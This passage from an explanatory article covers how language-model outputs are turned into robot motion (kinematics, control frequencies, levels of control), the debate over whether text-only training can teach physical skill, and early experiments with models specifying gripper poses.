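# Robot control from language-model outputs and whether text-only training can yield reliable physical action

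## How a sentence becomes a robot's movement

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can direct robots. A person types an instruction, a program sends it to the model with information about the robot's surroundings, and other software turns the model's reply into motion. In early systems, the model chose from a list of ready-made skills. By 2026, general-purpose models were writing target positions for a robot's gripper directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way on 42 simulated tasks. It outscored all 40 robot-specific systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard but failed more than three-quarters of its attempts.

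GPT-6 Astra reads images as well as text, and OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Its results therefore don't show whether a model trained only on text could control a robot reliably. The answer depends partly on how much of the work of moving the robot the language model does. One short instruction can show how that work is divided.

### From the instruction to the motors

Before a robot arm can follow the instruction "put the block in the bowl", some part of the system has to work out where the block is, in metres from the arm's base. A single camera image gives only the block's direction. If the camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and the block appears 100 pixels right of centre, the block is 100/500 × 0.60 = 0.12 m to the right at a depth of 0.60 m, and 0.132 m to the right at a depth of 0.66 m. A 10% error in depth therefore shifts the estimated position 12 mm sideways and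 60 mm towards or away from the camera, which is enough for the gripper to miss the block. Engineers often add a depth camera for this reason. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra three colour views and no depth data, so the model had to estimate distances from the images.

The next step is to choose where the gripper should go. The gripper is the arm's working end, or end effector, and its position and orientation together are called its pose. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on a physical two-armed robot and had each model write seven numbers per arm: x, y and z for position, yaw, pitch and roll for orientation, and one for how far the gripper opens. Putting our block in the bowl takes perhaps seven such targets, in which the gripper moves above the block, goes down, closes, rises, crosses to the bowl, lowers and opens.

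Motors turn joints, though, and a joint has no x or y. Inverse kinematics is the calculation of joint angles that bring the end effector to a wanted pose, and a flat arm with two joints shows how it works. Let both links be 0.3 m long, with the shoulder at the origin. Measure the shoulder angle q₁ from the x-axis and the elbow angle q₂ from the line of the first link. The tip then sits at

x = 0.3 cos q₁ + 0.3 cos(q₁ + q₂)

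y = 0.3 sin q₁ + 0.3 sin(q₁ + q₂)

The problem is to run these equations backwards for the target (0.3, 0.3). The University of Illinois' *Chapter 6. Inverse Kinematics*, from a robotics textbook, begins with the observation that only the elbow changes the distance d between shoulder and tip. For links of length L₁ and L₂ this gives

cos q₂ = (d² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2L₁L₂) = (0.18 − 0.09 − 0.09) / 0.18 = 0

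and so q₂ is either 90° or −90°. Take 90°. With the shoulder at 0° the tip would lie in the direction 45° from the x-axis. The target lies at 45° too, so the shoulder has no need to turn, and q₁ = 0°. A ruler confirms it: 0.3 m along the x-axis, a right-angle turn, 0.3 m up. The other elbow angle, −90°, goes with a shoulder angle of 90°, which takes the arm up first and then across.

Some targets have no solution. This arm reaches 0.6 m, and the point (0.5, 0.5) is 0.71 m away, so the formula gives a cosine of 1.78, which is impossible. Northwestern University's *Inverse Kinematics of Open Chains* notes that a target at full reach has one solution, with the arm straight. In three dimensions, an arm needs six joints to set position and orientation freely. A seventh joint makes the number of solutions infinite, so the solver needs another criterion for choosing among them. It must also reject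 solutions that bend a joint past its limit or make the arm collide with itself.

Inverse kinematics determines the joint angles at the end of a movement but not the path to them. Suppose the software swings both joints at a steady speed from one solution, (0°, 90°), to the other, (90°, −90°). The tip starts and finishes at (0.3, 0.3). Halfway through, the angles are (45°, 0°), the arm is straight, and the tip is at (0.42, 0.42), 18 cm beyond the target, and may hit the bowl. This is why a path planner is used between the pose and the motors. In the experiments of *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), a planning program called cuRobo computes the joint trajectory to each target that GPT-6 Astra requests. Planners vary in how much of the scene they take into account. Zhang and colleagues warn that their conversion from targets to joint paths does not guarantee a safe or collision-free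 motion, and Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about theirs in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. As extra safeguards, Leet and colleagues clip commands to the arm's limits and cap how far the arm can travel in a single action.

Last, the motors have to follow the path. A common rule, proportional-derivative control, sets the torque at each joint to

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

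where Kp and Kd are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term pulls the joint towards its target and the second brakes it. The loop measures, recomputes and repeats very fast, and it needs to be accurate: with our arm at (0°, 90°), an error of one degree at the shoulder moves the tip by 7 mm. The rule also produces no holding torque when the error is zero. Unless the software compensates separately for gravity, an arm that works against its own weight settles a little below its target. Sag of this sort, along with the parallax of the cameras, tripped up every model that Leet and colleagues tested, though the stronger models compensated for it better.

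Such compensation has to come from above the motor loop. After each movement, Zhang and colleagues' software reports how far the gripper landed from the requested point (20 mm, say), and the model can correct the error in its next command. Control is closed-loop when new observations correct the next action, and open-loop when the system continues without them.

### How often each layer acts

Control frequency is the number of commands a layer issues per second, in hertz, and latency is the delay between an observation and the resulting action. Both vary widely between layers. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the software interface for a widely used research arm accepts commands and returns measurements of joint positions, speeds and torques at 1,000 Hz.

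A learned policy, which maps a robot's observations to its next action, often sits above the motor loop. These policies run at tens of hertz, sometimes more. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025), a humanoid's policy sets joint targets at 50 Hz and a proportional-derivative loop tracks them at 200 Hz. *NebulaVLA* (2026) pairs a planning module at about 10 Hz with an action module at about 20 Hz. Very large models are slower. The largest version of Google's 2023 model RT-2 ran at 1 to 3 Hz on cloud hardware, according to *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026).

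A call to a general-purpose language model takes seconds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports one call every 2.5 to 5 seconds (0.2 to 0.4 Hz) without extended reasoning, and *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports a median response time of 15.4 seconds. A 1,000 Hz motor loop completes about 15,000 cycles in 15.4 seconds.

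A partial remedy is for each call to return a batch of actions. In *ReTrace* (2026), a single reply contains ten small movements, which the robot carries out at 10 Hz, so each call covers about a second of motion. The model receives no new image during that second, so if the block slips in the third movement, the robot still carries out the other seven. In *RoboMATCH* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the model also writes a simple test for each batch, for example that the block has not shifted relative to the gripper by more than some threshold. A small local program checks the test at every control step and, during large movements, halts the arm if the test fails.

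Each layer corrects different errors. The motor loop compensates for friction, the weight of the block or a light knock within milliseconds, but if the target position is wrong, it will hold the gripper in the wrong place. A learned policy that receives fresh images several times a second can follow a block that slides as the fingers touch it. Corrections from a language model arrive seconds later, which is soon enough for a failed grasp, the wrong block, or a bowl that someone has moved. When the arm and block are stationary, this delay may only slow the task down. A legged robot needs much faster corrections. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping one balanced in real time requires roughly 83 Hz.

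### Where a language model can enter

A model can hand over to the rest of the system at several points, and its output looks quite different at each.

| Level | What the model writes for "put the block in the bowl" | What produces the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Pick up the block, then place it in the bowl" | Ready-made skills or a learned policy |
| Program | Code that looks up the block's position and calls a movement function | The running program and the functions it calls |
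| Pose | Position, orientation and opening of the gripper | Inverse kinematics, path planner, motor loop |
| Joint command | Joint angles or motor torques | The motor loop, or for torques the motors directly |

Plans and programs are forms of delegated control, in which the model does its part in advance and other software generates the movement. In direct control, the model itself outputs numerical motion targets, as poses or joint commands, with no learned motor policy below it. Direct control still relies on a good deal of engineering. Zhang and colleagues, who require that no learned policy stand between model and robot, allow inverse kinematics on the grounds that converting poses to joint angles is purely geometric.

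The level at which a model controls a robot can matter as much as the choice of model. Berman and colleagues connected the same models to robots in several ways. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Programs have the advantage of running at machine speed without further calls to the model. In a simulated piano test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote a controller that issued 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds, far faster than the model could have produced them one reply at a time. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models choose how to control the robot. The models mostly controlled it directly when the simulated world paused for their replies, and mostly wrote programs when it kept running.

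The level of the language model's output also affects what a success is evidence of. If the model writes "pick up the block" and a learned policy picks it up, the grasping skill came from the policy. Zhou and colleagues make this point about hybrid systems in general, whose scores mix the contributions of the model, the policy and the interface between them. When the language model outputs poses, it has to supply much more of the physical judgement.

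### Three kinds of model

A text-only model is a language model trained on text, including code, but not on images, video or robot recordings. A robot that uses one therefore needs a separate way to perceive its surroundings. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which separate vision modules examine the scene and pass their findings to the model as language. In our example, the model might receive the line "block at (0.42, −0.10, 0.03)".

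A multimodal model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, is a general-purpose language model that also takes images as input. A harness, the software that feeds a model observations and turns its text into robot commands, can send it camera pictures directly. Researchers often call their tests of these models zero-shot because they supply no training or demonstrations for the task. Even then, the developer may have trained the model on robot recordings, and whether it did is usually unknown.

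A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It learns from recorded demonstrations, in which people typically steer a robot by remote control. A closely related model, the world-action model, predicts future camera images together with the actions.

RT-2, the first model to be called a vision-language-action (VLA) model, shows how easily the form of a model's output can be confused with the data it was trained on. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains that RT-2 replied to each camera image with a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", in which three of the numbers stand for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Its commands were text, but its training included images and a large body of robot demonstrations. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's success with typed coordinates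 is evidence about the form of commands, not about text-only training. The opposite confusion can arise when a text-only model is paired with an object detector. The system can then see, and the detector deserves some of the credit for any success, but the language model's training is still text-only.

### What "reliably" requires

The question is whether a language model trained only on text could complete varied physical tasks at a high success rate and within a usable time, given a description of the scene in words or numbers and ordinary engineering software to turn its output into movement.

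The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot fully completes the task. Many studies report a more lenient score that also credits partial progress. The best models in Leet and colleagues' study averaged 45% to 48% on such a score, mostly from partly completed tasks. Small samples are also misleading, since ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a robot that fails a quarter of the time. The scenes also need to vary, because a program can already put the same block in the same bowl from the same starting position without a language model.

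Many simulations stop the clock while the model computes, which makes time easier to overlook. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 60 simulated tasks with deadlines, such as pressing an emergency stop within three seconds of a warning, and scored them with and without the model's delay. The best multimodal model succeeded in 19.0% of attempts with the clock stopped, and none exceeded 8.2% with it running. A task with a block and a bowl has no deadline this tight, but the robot must still finish within some limit to be useful. Leet and colleagues allowed 40 actions per trial, reasoning that a robot that needs twenty minutes for a simple job differs in practical value from one that does it promptly.

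There is no agreed threshold for a "high" success rate, and a factory would set one differently from a hobbyist. Human performance is at least a reference point. When people operated the robot by remote control in Zhao and colleagues' tasks, they completed every attempt, 96% of them within the time limits.

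## Arguments about what text can teach of physical action

The people who steered the robot in Zhao and colleagues' timed tasks had been handling objects since infancy, experience that a text-only model lacks. Philosophers, linguists and roboticists disagree about how much of that experience text can replace, and their oldest arguments predate large language models by decades.

### Words defined by other words

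In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains an unfamiliar word only with other unfamiliar words, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Code-breakers manage something similar with dead languages, but they already speak a language and know the world that the texts describe. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system that only manipulates symbols could get their meaning from anything except more symbols.

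Harnad proposed tying a basic vocabulary to the senses. A learner sees many horses, picks up the features that separate them from mules and donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to whatever has those features. "Stripes" gets its meaning in the same way. Someone who knows both words and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes can then recognise the first zebra they see. Harnad therefore gave language a large role once the elementary words are tied to the senses, and he thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed his criticism only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Extending it to language models takes a further argument.

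In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers use expressions to get across, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. The model cannot learn this relation because its training data contains only the expressions.

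Bender and Koller illustrate this with two castaways on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in to answer in one castaway's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" and could not build one, because it doesn't know which objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

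Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus example is a poor guide to how well a text-trained system can converse. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, because they allow that models learn a useful reflection of meaning in the patterns of text. Their concession about a second example matters more for robots. In that example, a model trained on Java source code is asked to run a program, which they think is impossible because the code alone doesn't show what running it does. Colleagues objected that public code is full of unit tests, which list inputs with the expected outputs. Bender and Koller accept that a learner equipped to interpret the tests could conceivably learn what Java means. The same goes for robot geometry, because a textbook that works out where an arm's tip ends up for given joint angles also gives an input with its output.

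In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) classify learners by what they have been exposed to, starting with a small collection of text and widening to the internet's text, then perception, physical action and social life. They ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with the internet's text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll, but not how their firmness, texture and sizes compare. Video would help it compare their firmness, but it would probably misjudge the force each one needs, since people treat baseballs so roughly. They argue that only a learner that acts can appreciate that the orange and the baseball can be handled similarly, while the orange and the banana both have peels and can be eaten.

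Bisk and colleagues also expected that a learner could not tell from any amount of video whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, so the paper seems to have underestimated how much everyday physics people write down. But answering them correctly doesn't show that a model could control the throw.

### Skills that people rarely describe

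In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is far easier to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests like adults than to make them see and move like a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have perceived and moved for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, so the abilities that feel effortless to people are the most intricate. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, is about difficulty rather than text, but it bears on what text can teach because people have little reason to describe what they do without effort. Cookery writers, for example, tell readers to crack an egg but not how hard to hit it.

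Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, turned the gap into a sum. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. Sixteen waking hours a day for four years come to 84 million seconds, so a four-year-old has taken in

84,000,000 s × 20,000,000 bytes/s ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes

which LeCun rounded to 10¹⁵. He set this against 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. The child is ahead by a factor of 50.

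The factor is uncertain. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites another estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is ten times lower, and adds that the real information content is probably lower by further orders of magnitude. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun now puts both the child's visual input and the internet's text at about 10¹⁴ bytes. On those figures the child has no lead, and the argument depends on what the bytes contain. LeCun argues that video is repetitive but rich in evidence of how objects fall and move, and that children learn gravity from it without labels.

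*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) lends some support to this. Its model acquired a broad range of visual abilities from a few hundred hours of video of one child's everyday life. That result favours learning from video, and it also shows that the total number of bytes matters little. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) starts from a premise close to LeCun's, that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise in the physical world. But it counts text, along with images and video, as a record of that experience.

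Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company builds wheeled warehouse robots, thinks that even video is not enough to teach robots dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises companies that train humanoid robots on films of people's hands, which don't record touch. His objection applies more strongly to text. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In one video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In another, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, goes back to straightening the matches in the box, and takes about four times as long.

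Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that people had already found ways to store and transmit. Nobody has a comparable method for recording touch and playing it back, so there is no large collection of touch data for a machine to learn from. The match experiment supports this argument less than it seems to, because the woman with numbed fingertips did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. She was slower and less sure without fingertip touch, but she also had a lifetime of practice with touch, which no text-only model has.

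### What text does contain

People have written down a great deal of what moving a robot requires, including geometry, mechanics and working programs. Consider how hard a two-fingered gripper must squeeze to lift a block. Friction at each finger can support at most μF, where F is the squeezing force and μ the friction coefficient. Two fingers must carry the weight mg, so

F ≥ mg / (2μ)

To lift a 0.2 kg block with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5, each finger of a two-finger gripper must press with about 2 N. A text-only model can learn the formula and typical values of μ from physics books, which gives it a reasonable first guess. But if this particular block is dusty and μ is 0.2, each finger needs 4.9 N, and at 2 N the block slides out. No book lists μ for this block, so the robot would have to measure it, for example by lifting slightly and checking for slip. Squeezing at 10 N every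 time would avoid the measurement, but a force that is fine for wood could break eggs.

This assumes that training on text leaves a model with usable structure, not just remembered phrases. In one test, researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that they could read the board position from its internal activity. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who considers this compelling evidence that language models build models of the world. Othello is a favourable case, however, because the moves completely determine the board.

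Real text gives a similar but looser result. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2, a family of text-only models, and trained a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. The formula also worked for places it had not been fitted to. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick came closer to a robot's situation in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They showed text-only models a grid drawn in characters, with a mark on one side and the label "left", and then asked about related words such as "right". They also ran a similar test with colour names and numerical colour codes. Small models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 often extended the scheme to words it had not been shown. This suggests it had already learned how directions and colours relate and needed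 only a few examples to connect them to a particular grid or code.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general reason for such findings in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). As language models and image models improve, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. Huh and colleagues suggest that both are converging on the structure of the world that produced the words and pictures, though the match they measured was still far from complete.

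*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) defines learning a world model as recovering, in some non-trivial way, the hidden variables that generated the data. For a network trained on text, the question is then which hidden variables affect what people write. The positions of cities affect countless sentences about journeys, borders and weather. The force of a grip on an egg affects hardly any, except when the egg breaks. Training on text therefore rewards a network much more for learning where cities are than for learning how hard to grip an egg.

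In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that have no senses but can still think, for instance about mathematics. If so, a lack of senses is not enough to show that a language model cannot think or understand.

### Meaning and motor skill

The claim that text cannot give a model the meaning of words neither implies nor follows from the claim that text cannot give it motor skill, though people often conflate the two in this debate.

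Even if Bender and Koller are right that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, robots can act precisely without it. Factory robots place parts with great precision without knowing what anything refers to, and inverse kinematics works whether or not any part of the system understands the word "target". A lack of meaning does prevent a system from connecting the word "block" in an instruction to the object on the table. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has this problem because nobody can show it a coconut. In a robot system, an object detector can make the connection for the language model.

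Harnad anticipated this move and objected that people who proposed to connect a symbol system to peripheral devices badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the things that symbols refer to. Detectors have largely overcome this difficulty for a block on a clear table, but the objection is stronger for the corner of a crumpled towel. In both cases the objection applies to the perception module, and a better module would resolve it.

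Even if text cannot teach motor skill, a robot that fails to grip an object may still understand what gripping is. A person paralysed from birth can understand "grasp", and people born with little or no sight can use colour words much as sighted people do. Brooks accepts that language models became proficient without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need, but he still denies that robots will learn dexterity from video.

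Different evidence also bears on the two claims. Bender and Koller say that the quantity of text is irrelevant to their point, so more writing about eggs would not affect it. Brooks's objection depends on what people happen to have recorded. If engineers typed out millions of grips as columns of forces and slips, a model might learn a good deal about gripping from them. Its training data would still be text, but the model would no longer be text-only, because it would have learned from robot recordings. The obstacle to motor skill is thus mostly a shortage of records of physical action, and much less the text format itself.

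### How closely models' ratings of words match people's

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured part of the gap between reading about the world and experiencing it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* compared models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with human ratings from two existing surveys, which had 829 and 3,500 participants. Of the 18 rating scales, seven were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six asked how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five asked how much they experience it through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head or torso.

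The team gave four models from 2023 nearly the same instructions as the human raters, four times each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images. At first the models responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked to what extent "human beings" experience each word. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no sign of lower agreement.

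| Scales | Text-only models (GPT-3.5, PaLM) | Models also trained on images (GPT-4, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Sensory | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Motor | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

All six sensory and motor matches come from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be poor because people describe movement less often than sights and sounds, and because motor concepts may depend more on having a body.

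Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of images by calculating how much closer GPT-4 came than GPT-3.5 to human ratings on each scale. The gains were largest on scales that correlate with sight in the human ratings, such as how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The strength of a scale's link to sight explained about 70% of the variation in these gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its use of images, and OpenAI has disclosed little about either model, so this association doesn't isolate the effect of images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4, so better training on text may account for some of the apparent benefit of images.

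A follow-up suggests caution about what the ratings measure. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a multimodal model, on human sensory and motor ratings. The correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised the English figure to 0.58. The Dutch set contained only sensory ratings, yet it also raised the correlation for motor features from 0.11 to 0.35. Before fine-tuning, the model's scores on the visual scale had no positive correlation with people's (−0.08), even though the model accepts images.

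The extra training used only numbers attached to words, with no body or pictures. The model's ratings improved much less when the researchers trained it on question-and-answer versions of the task, so the benefits also depended on the format. Some of the original gap may therefore be a failure to use the rating scale as people do. The ratings are evidence about sensory and motor concepts, and nobody would expect the retrained model to be better at picking up a match, so they bear more on the dispute over meaning than on the dispute over skill.

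### What each position predicts

None of these writers predicts how a text-only model would do if it received the coordinates of objects and had to choose a robot's movements. The table shows what their arguments most naturally imply for that case.

| Position | Planning | Coarse motion | Precise contact | Fast reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words need grounding (Harnad; Bender and Koller) | Plausible plans that break down in unfamiliar situations | Possible if another component links words to objects | No separate prediction | No separate prediction |
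| Understanding needs action (Bisk and colleagues) | Good for well-documented tasks | Mistakes about size and shape | Poor without experience of handling | Poor without experience of handling |
| Moravec's paradox | Easy | Hard | Very hard | Very hard |
| Text lacks the data of the senses (LeCun) | Weak where physics decides the outcome | Weak | Weak, better after video | Weak, better after video |
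| Dexterity needs touch (Brooks) | Good | Workable to within a few centimetres | Poor, even after video | Poor when an object slips |
| Text holds the structure of the world (Gurnee and Tegmark; Patel and Pavlick) | Good | Good, given coordinates | Partial, and dependent on measurements during the task | Good where a program can be written beforehand |

Failures in precise contact would do little to distinguish these positions, since nearly all of them imply that it will be difficult. Reliable success would be more informative and would count heavily against Brooks's position, particularly if the robot had no force sensors.

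Fast reaction is a poor test for a different reason. A model that needs seconds to reply will miss a falling cup however much it knows about cups. A fair test lets the model write a program in advance, as the multimodal GPT-6 Astra did for the simulated piano, and then checks whether the program reacts correctly.

The positions differ most on coarse motion. Moravec's paradox and LeCun's argument both suggest that moving an arm around a cluttered table should be hard for a system trained only on text. If text conveys the structure of space, a list of coordinates should be enough for such a system to do it. Researchers have tested this with text-only models, in simulation and on real arms.

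## Experiments in which a text-only model specifies the movements

Researchers ran most of these tests in 2023 and 2024, with language models much weaker than today's. In each test, the model received a description of the scene in words or numbers and replied with a movement, usually a list of gripper positions.

The papers often use the label "text-only" loosely. Several teams describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, but OpenAI introduced it in March 2023 as a model that also accepts images, and Xu and colleagues, in their study of word ratings, count it among the models trained on images. A GPT-4 result therefore shows what a model can do from a written description of a scene, but the model may have learned some of what it knows about bowls and bottles from pictures. Stricter evidence comes from models trained only on text, such as text-davinci-003 (from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generation), Meta's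 Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B.

### One command, number by number

The simplest test used Llama 3 70B and no camera. In *LLM Granularity for On-the-Fly Robot Control*, Wang, Robbiani and Guo (2024) connected the model to a Sawyer, a research arm with seven joints. A person watched the arm and typed each command, which the model turned into numbers. Readers can follow a command from start to finish in the published logs.

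The model could call a function that moves the gripper to a pose, given as three numbers for position in metres and four for orientation as a quaternion, a standard way to write a rotation. At the start, the gripper was at (0.458, 0.148, 0.020) and pointed down. The person typed a command to move to x = 0.46, y = 0.15 and z = 0.5. Llama 3 replied with a function call with those three numbers and an orientation of w = 1 and x = y = z = 0. The arm's own software worked out the joint angles, moved the arm and returned the pose it had reached, (0.461, 0.150, 0.552). The gripper was within 2 mm of the target horizontally but 5 cm too high. In its reply, Llama 3 described this difference as normal for a robot.

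The orientation went worse. The person had not mentioned it, but the function required a value, and the model's four numbers stand for "no rotation" relative to the arm's base. The angle θ between two orientations q₁ and q₂ satisfies

cos(θ/2) = |q₁ · q₂|

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The logged orientations before and after the move give 0.0147, so θ is about 178°. The gripper had turned upside down, yet the model's reply described the orientation as close to the original.

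The next command was "move the arm up", and Llama 3 called the function with (0, 0, 1). This is the usual textbook notation for the direction "up", but the function takes a position, and (0, 0, 1) is the point one metre above the arm's base. The gripper rose 50 cm and also moved 49 cm sideways.

Both mistakes concern conventions, which an engineer could spell out in the prompt. No object was involved, so they are weak evidence about whether the model knows how objects behave. The test consists of a few commands with no success rate, and the logs use a simulated clock, so the runs were probably in a simulator. The team concluded that commands with numbers work much better than vague ones. With a wheeled robot, the model likewise set a speed of zero for "move back" but passed on a request for 0.05 metres per second over five seconds exactly.

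### Thirty household tasks from one prompt

Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2024), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, used cameras instead of a human observer and gave GPT-4 whole tasks. The 30 tasks came from recent robotics papers and included "place the apple in the bowl", "open the bottle cap", "unplug the charger" and "draw a five-pointed star". The robot was again a Sawyer arm, but this time a physical one. It tried each task five times, with the objects in new positions each time.

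For the apple and the bowl, GPT-4 first wrote a call to the function detect_object. A separate vision model found the two objects in a picture taken from above, and the software used depth data to draw a three-dimensional box around each. GPT-4 received the position, orientation and dimensions of the boxes as text. It then wrote a plan in words, followed by a Python program that computed a dense series of gripper poses. Each pose had four numbers, three for position and one for rotation about the vertical axis, so the gripper could turn but not tilt. The arm moved through the poses without using any new camera images.

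After the attempt, a tracking program gave GPT-4 the objects' paths as numbers, and the model judged from them whether the task had succeeded. If it judged that the task had failed, the scene was reset for another attempt, and the new prompt included a summary of what had gone wrong.

GPT-4 wrote a program in advance, which makes this a form of delegated control. But the program had no ready-made skills such as "grasp" or "place", so GPT-4 supplied every height, angle and distance in the path.

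The prompt was the same for all 30 tasks and contained no worked examples. It defined the coordinates, listed the available functions and advised the model to break the task into steps, describe the shape of the path in words before computing it, name the part of the object to hold, and watch for collisions. Kwon and colleagues then removed pieces of the prompt and repeated five of the tasks. The instructions to reason step by step mattered most. Without them, GPT-4 often forgot to open or close the gripper, or failed to line it up with a graspable side of the object. Oddly, removing one phrase about clearing objects and the tabletop lowered the success rate, yet the model still did well without any of the collision advice. With five trials on each of five tasks, one attempt changes a score by four percentage points, so small differences between prompts mean little.

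GPT-4 could perform most of the 30 tasks at least some of the time. In a simulated version where the software supplied exact object positions, its overall success rate was 57.3% (86 of 150 attempts). Code as Policies, an earlier method that relied on ready-made movement functions and 77 worked examples, reached 22.0%. It was nearly perfect at simple pick-and-place and failed at everything more complex. With up to 20 extra examples, its best score on ten tasks that the examples did not cover was 34.0% (17 of 50 attempts), compared with 46.0% (23 of 50) for the prompt without examples, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

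Some of the success criteria were generous. "Use the sponge to clean the can" counted as done once the sponge touched the can, and any wiping motion on the plate counted as wiping it. These criteria test whether the arm goes to the right place and makes roughly the right movement, but not how well it controls force.

An inaccurate gripper pose caused 48.3% of the real robot's failures, the largest share. Errors in the plan, such as closing the gripper before lowering it, caused 25.9%. The rest came from badly written functions, the object detector and the camera calibration. The description of the scene can lead to a bad pose. For example, GPT-4 always tried at first to pick up a bowl by its centre, where there is nothing to hold. A bounding box does not show whether an object is hollow, and the detector often could not find the rim when GPT-4 queried it. After two rounds of re-planning the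 arm gripped the rim, but the success rate rose only from 0% to 20%.

Kwon and colleagues also compared the program with a version in which GPT-4 typed out every pose as numbers. The two did about equally well on most tasks. On the intricate shapes, the circle and the star, programs succeeded in 60% of attempts and typed numbers in 10%. A circle 10 cm wide takes two short formulas,

x = x₀ + 0.05 cos t

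y = y₀ + 0.05 sin t

which appear in countless books and programs. Typing the same circle as dozens of coordinates gives the model a chance to slip at each one. The earlier point about text holding geometry and working code gets direct support here, since the model did best where it could use exactly that material.

The support for strictly text-only training is weaker. Of the five models the team tested, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus always produced a program that ran. Llama 2 70B Chat, the only one known to have been trained on text alone, did so 36.0% of the time, and a program that runs can still fail the task. Llama 2 was also worse at programming than the other models, so the comparison cannot show that a lack of training on images held it back.

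### Learning a movement from examples in the prompt

Some experiments use in-context learning, where the prompt contains examples of a movement. The model continues the pattern or adapts it to a new scene while its weights stay the same.

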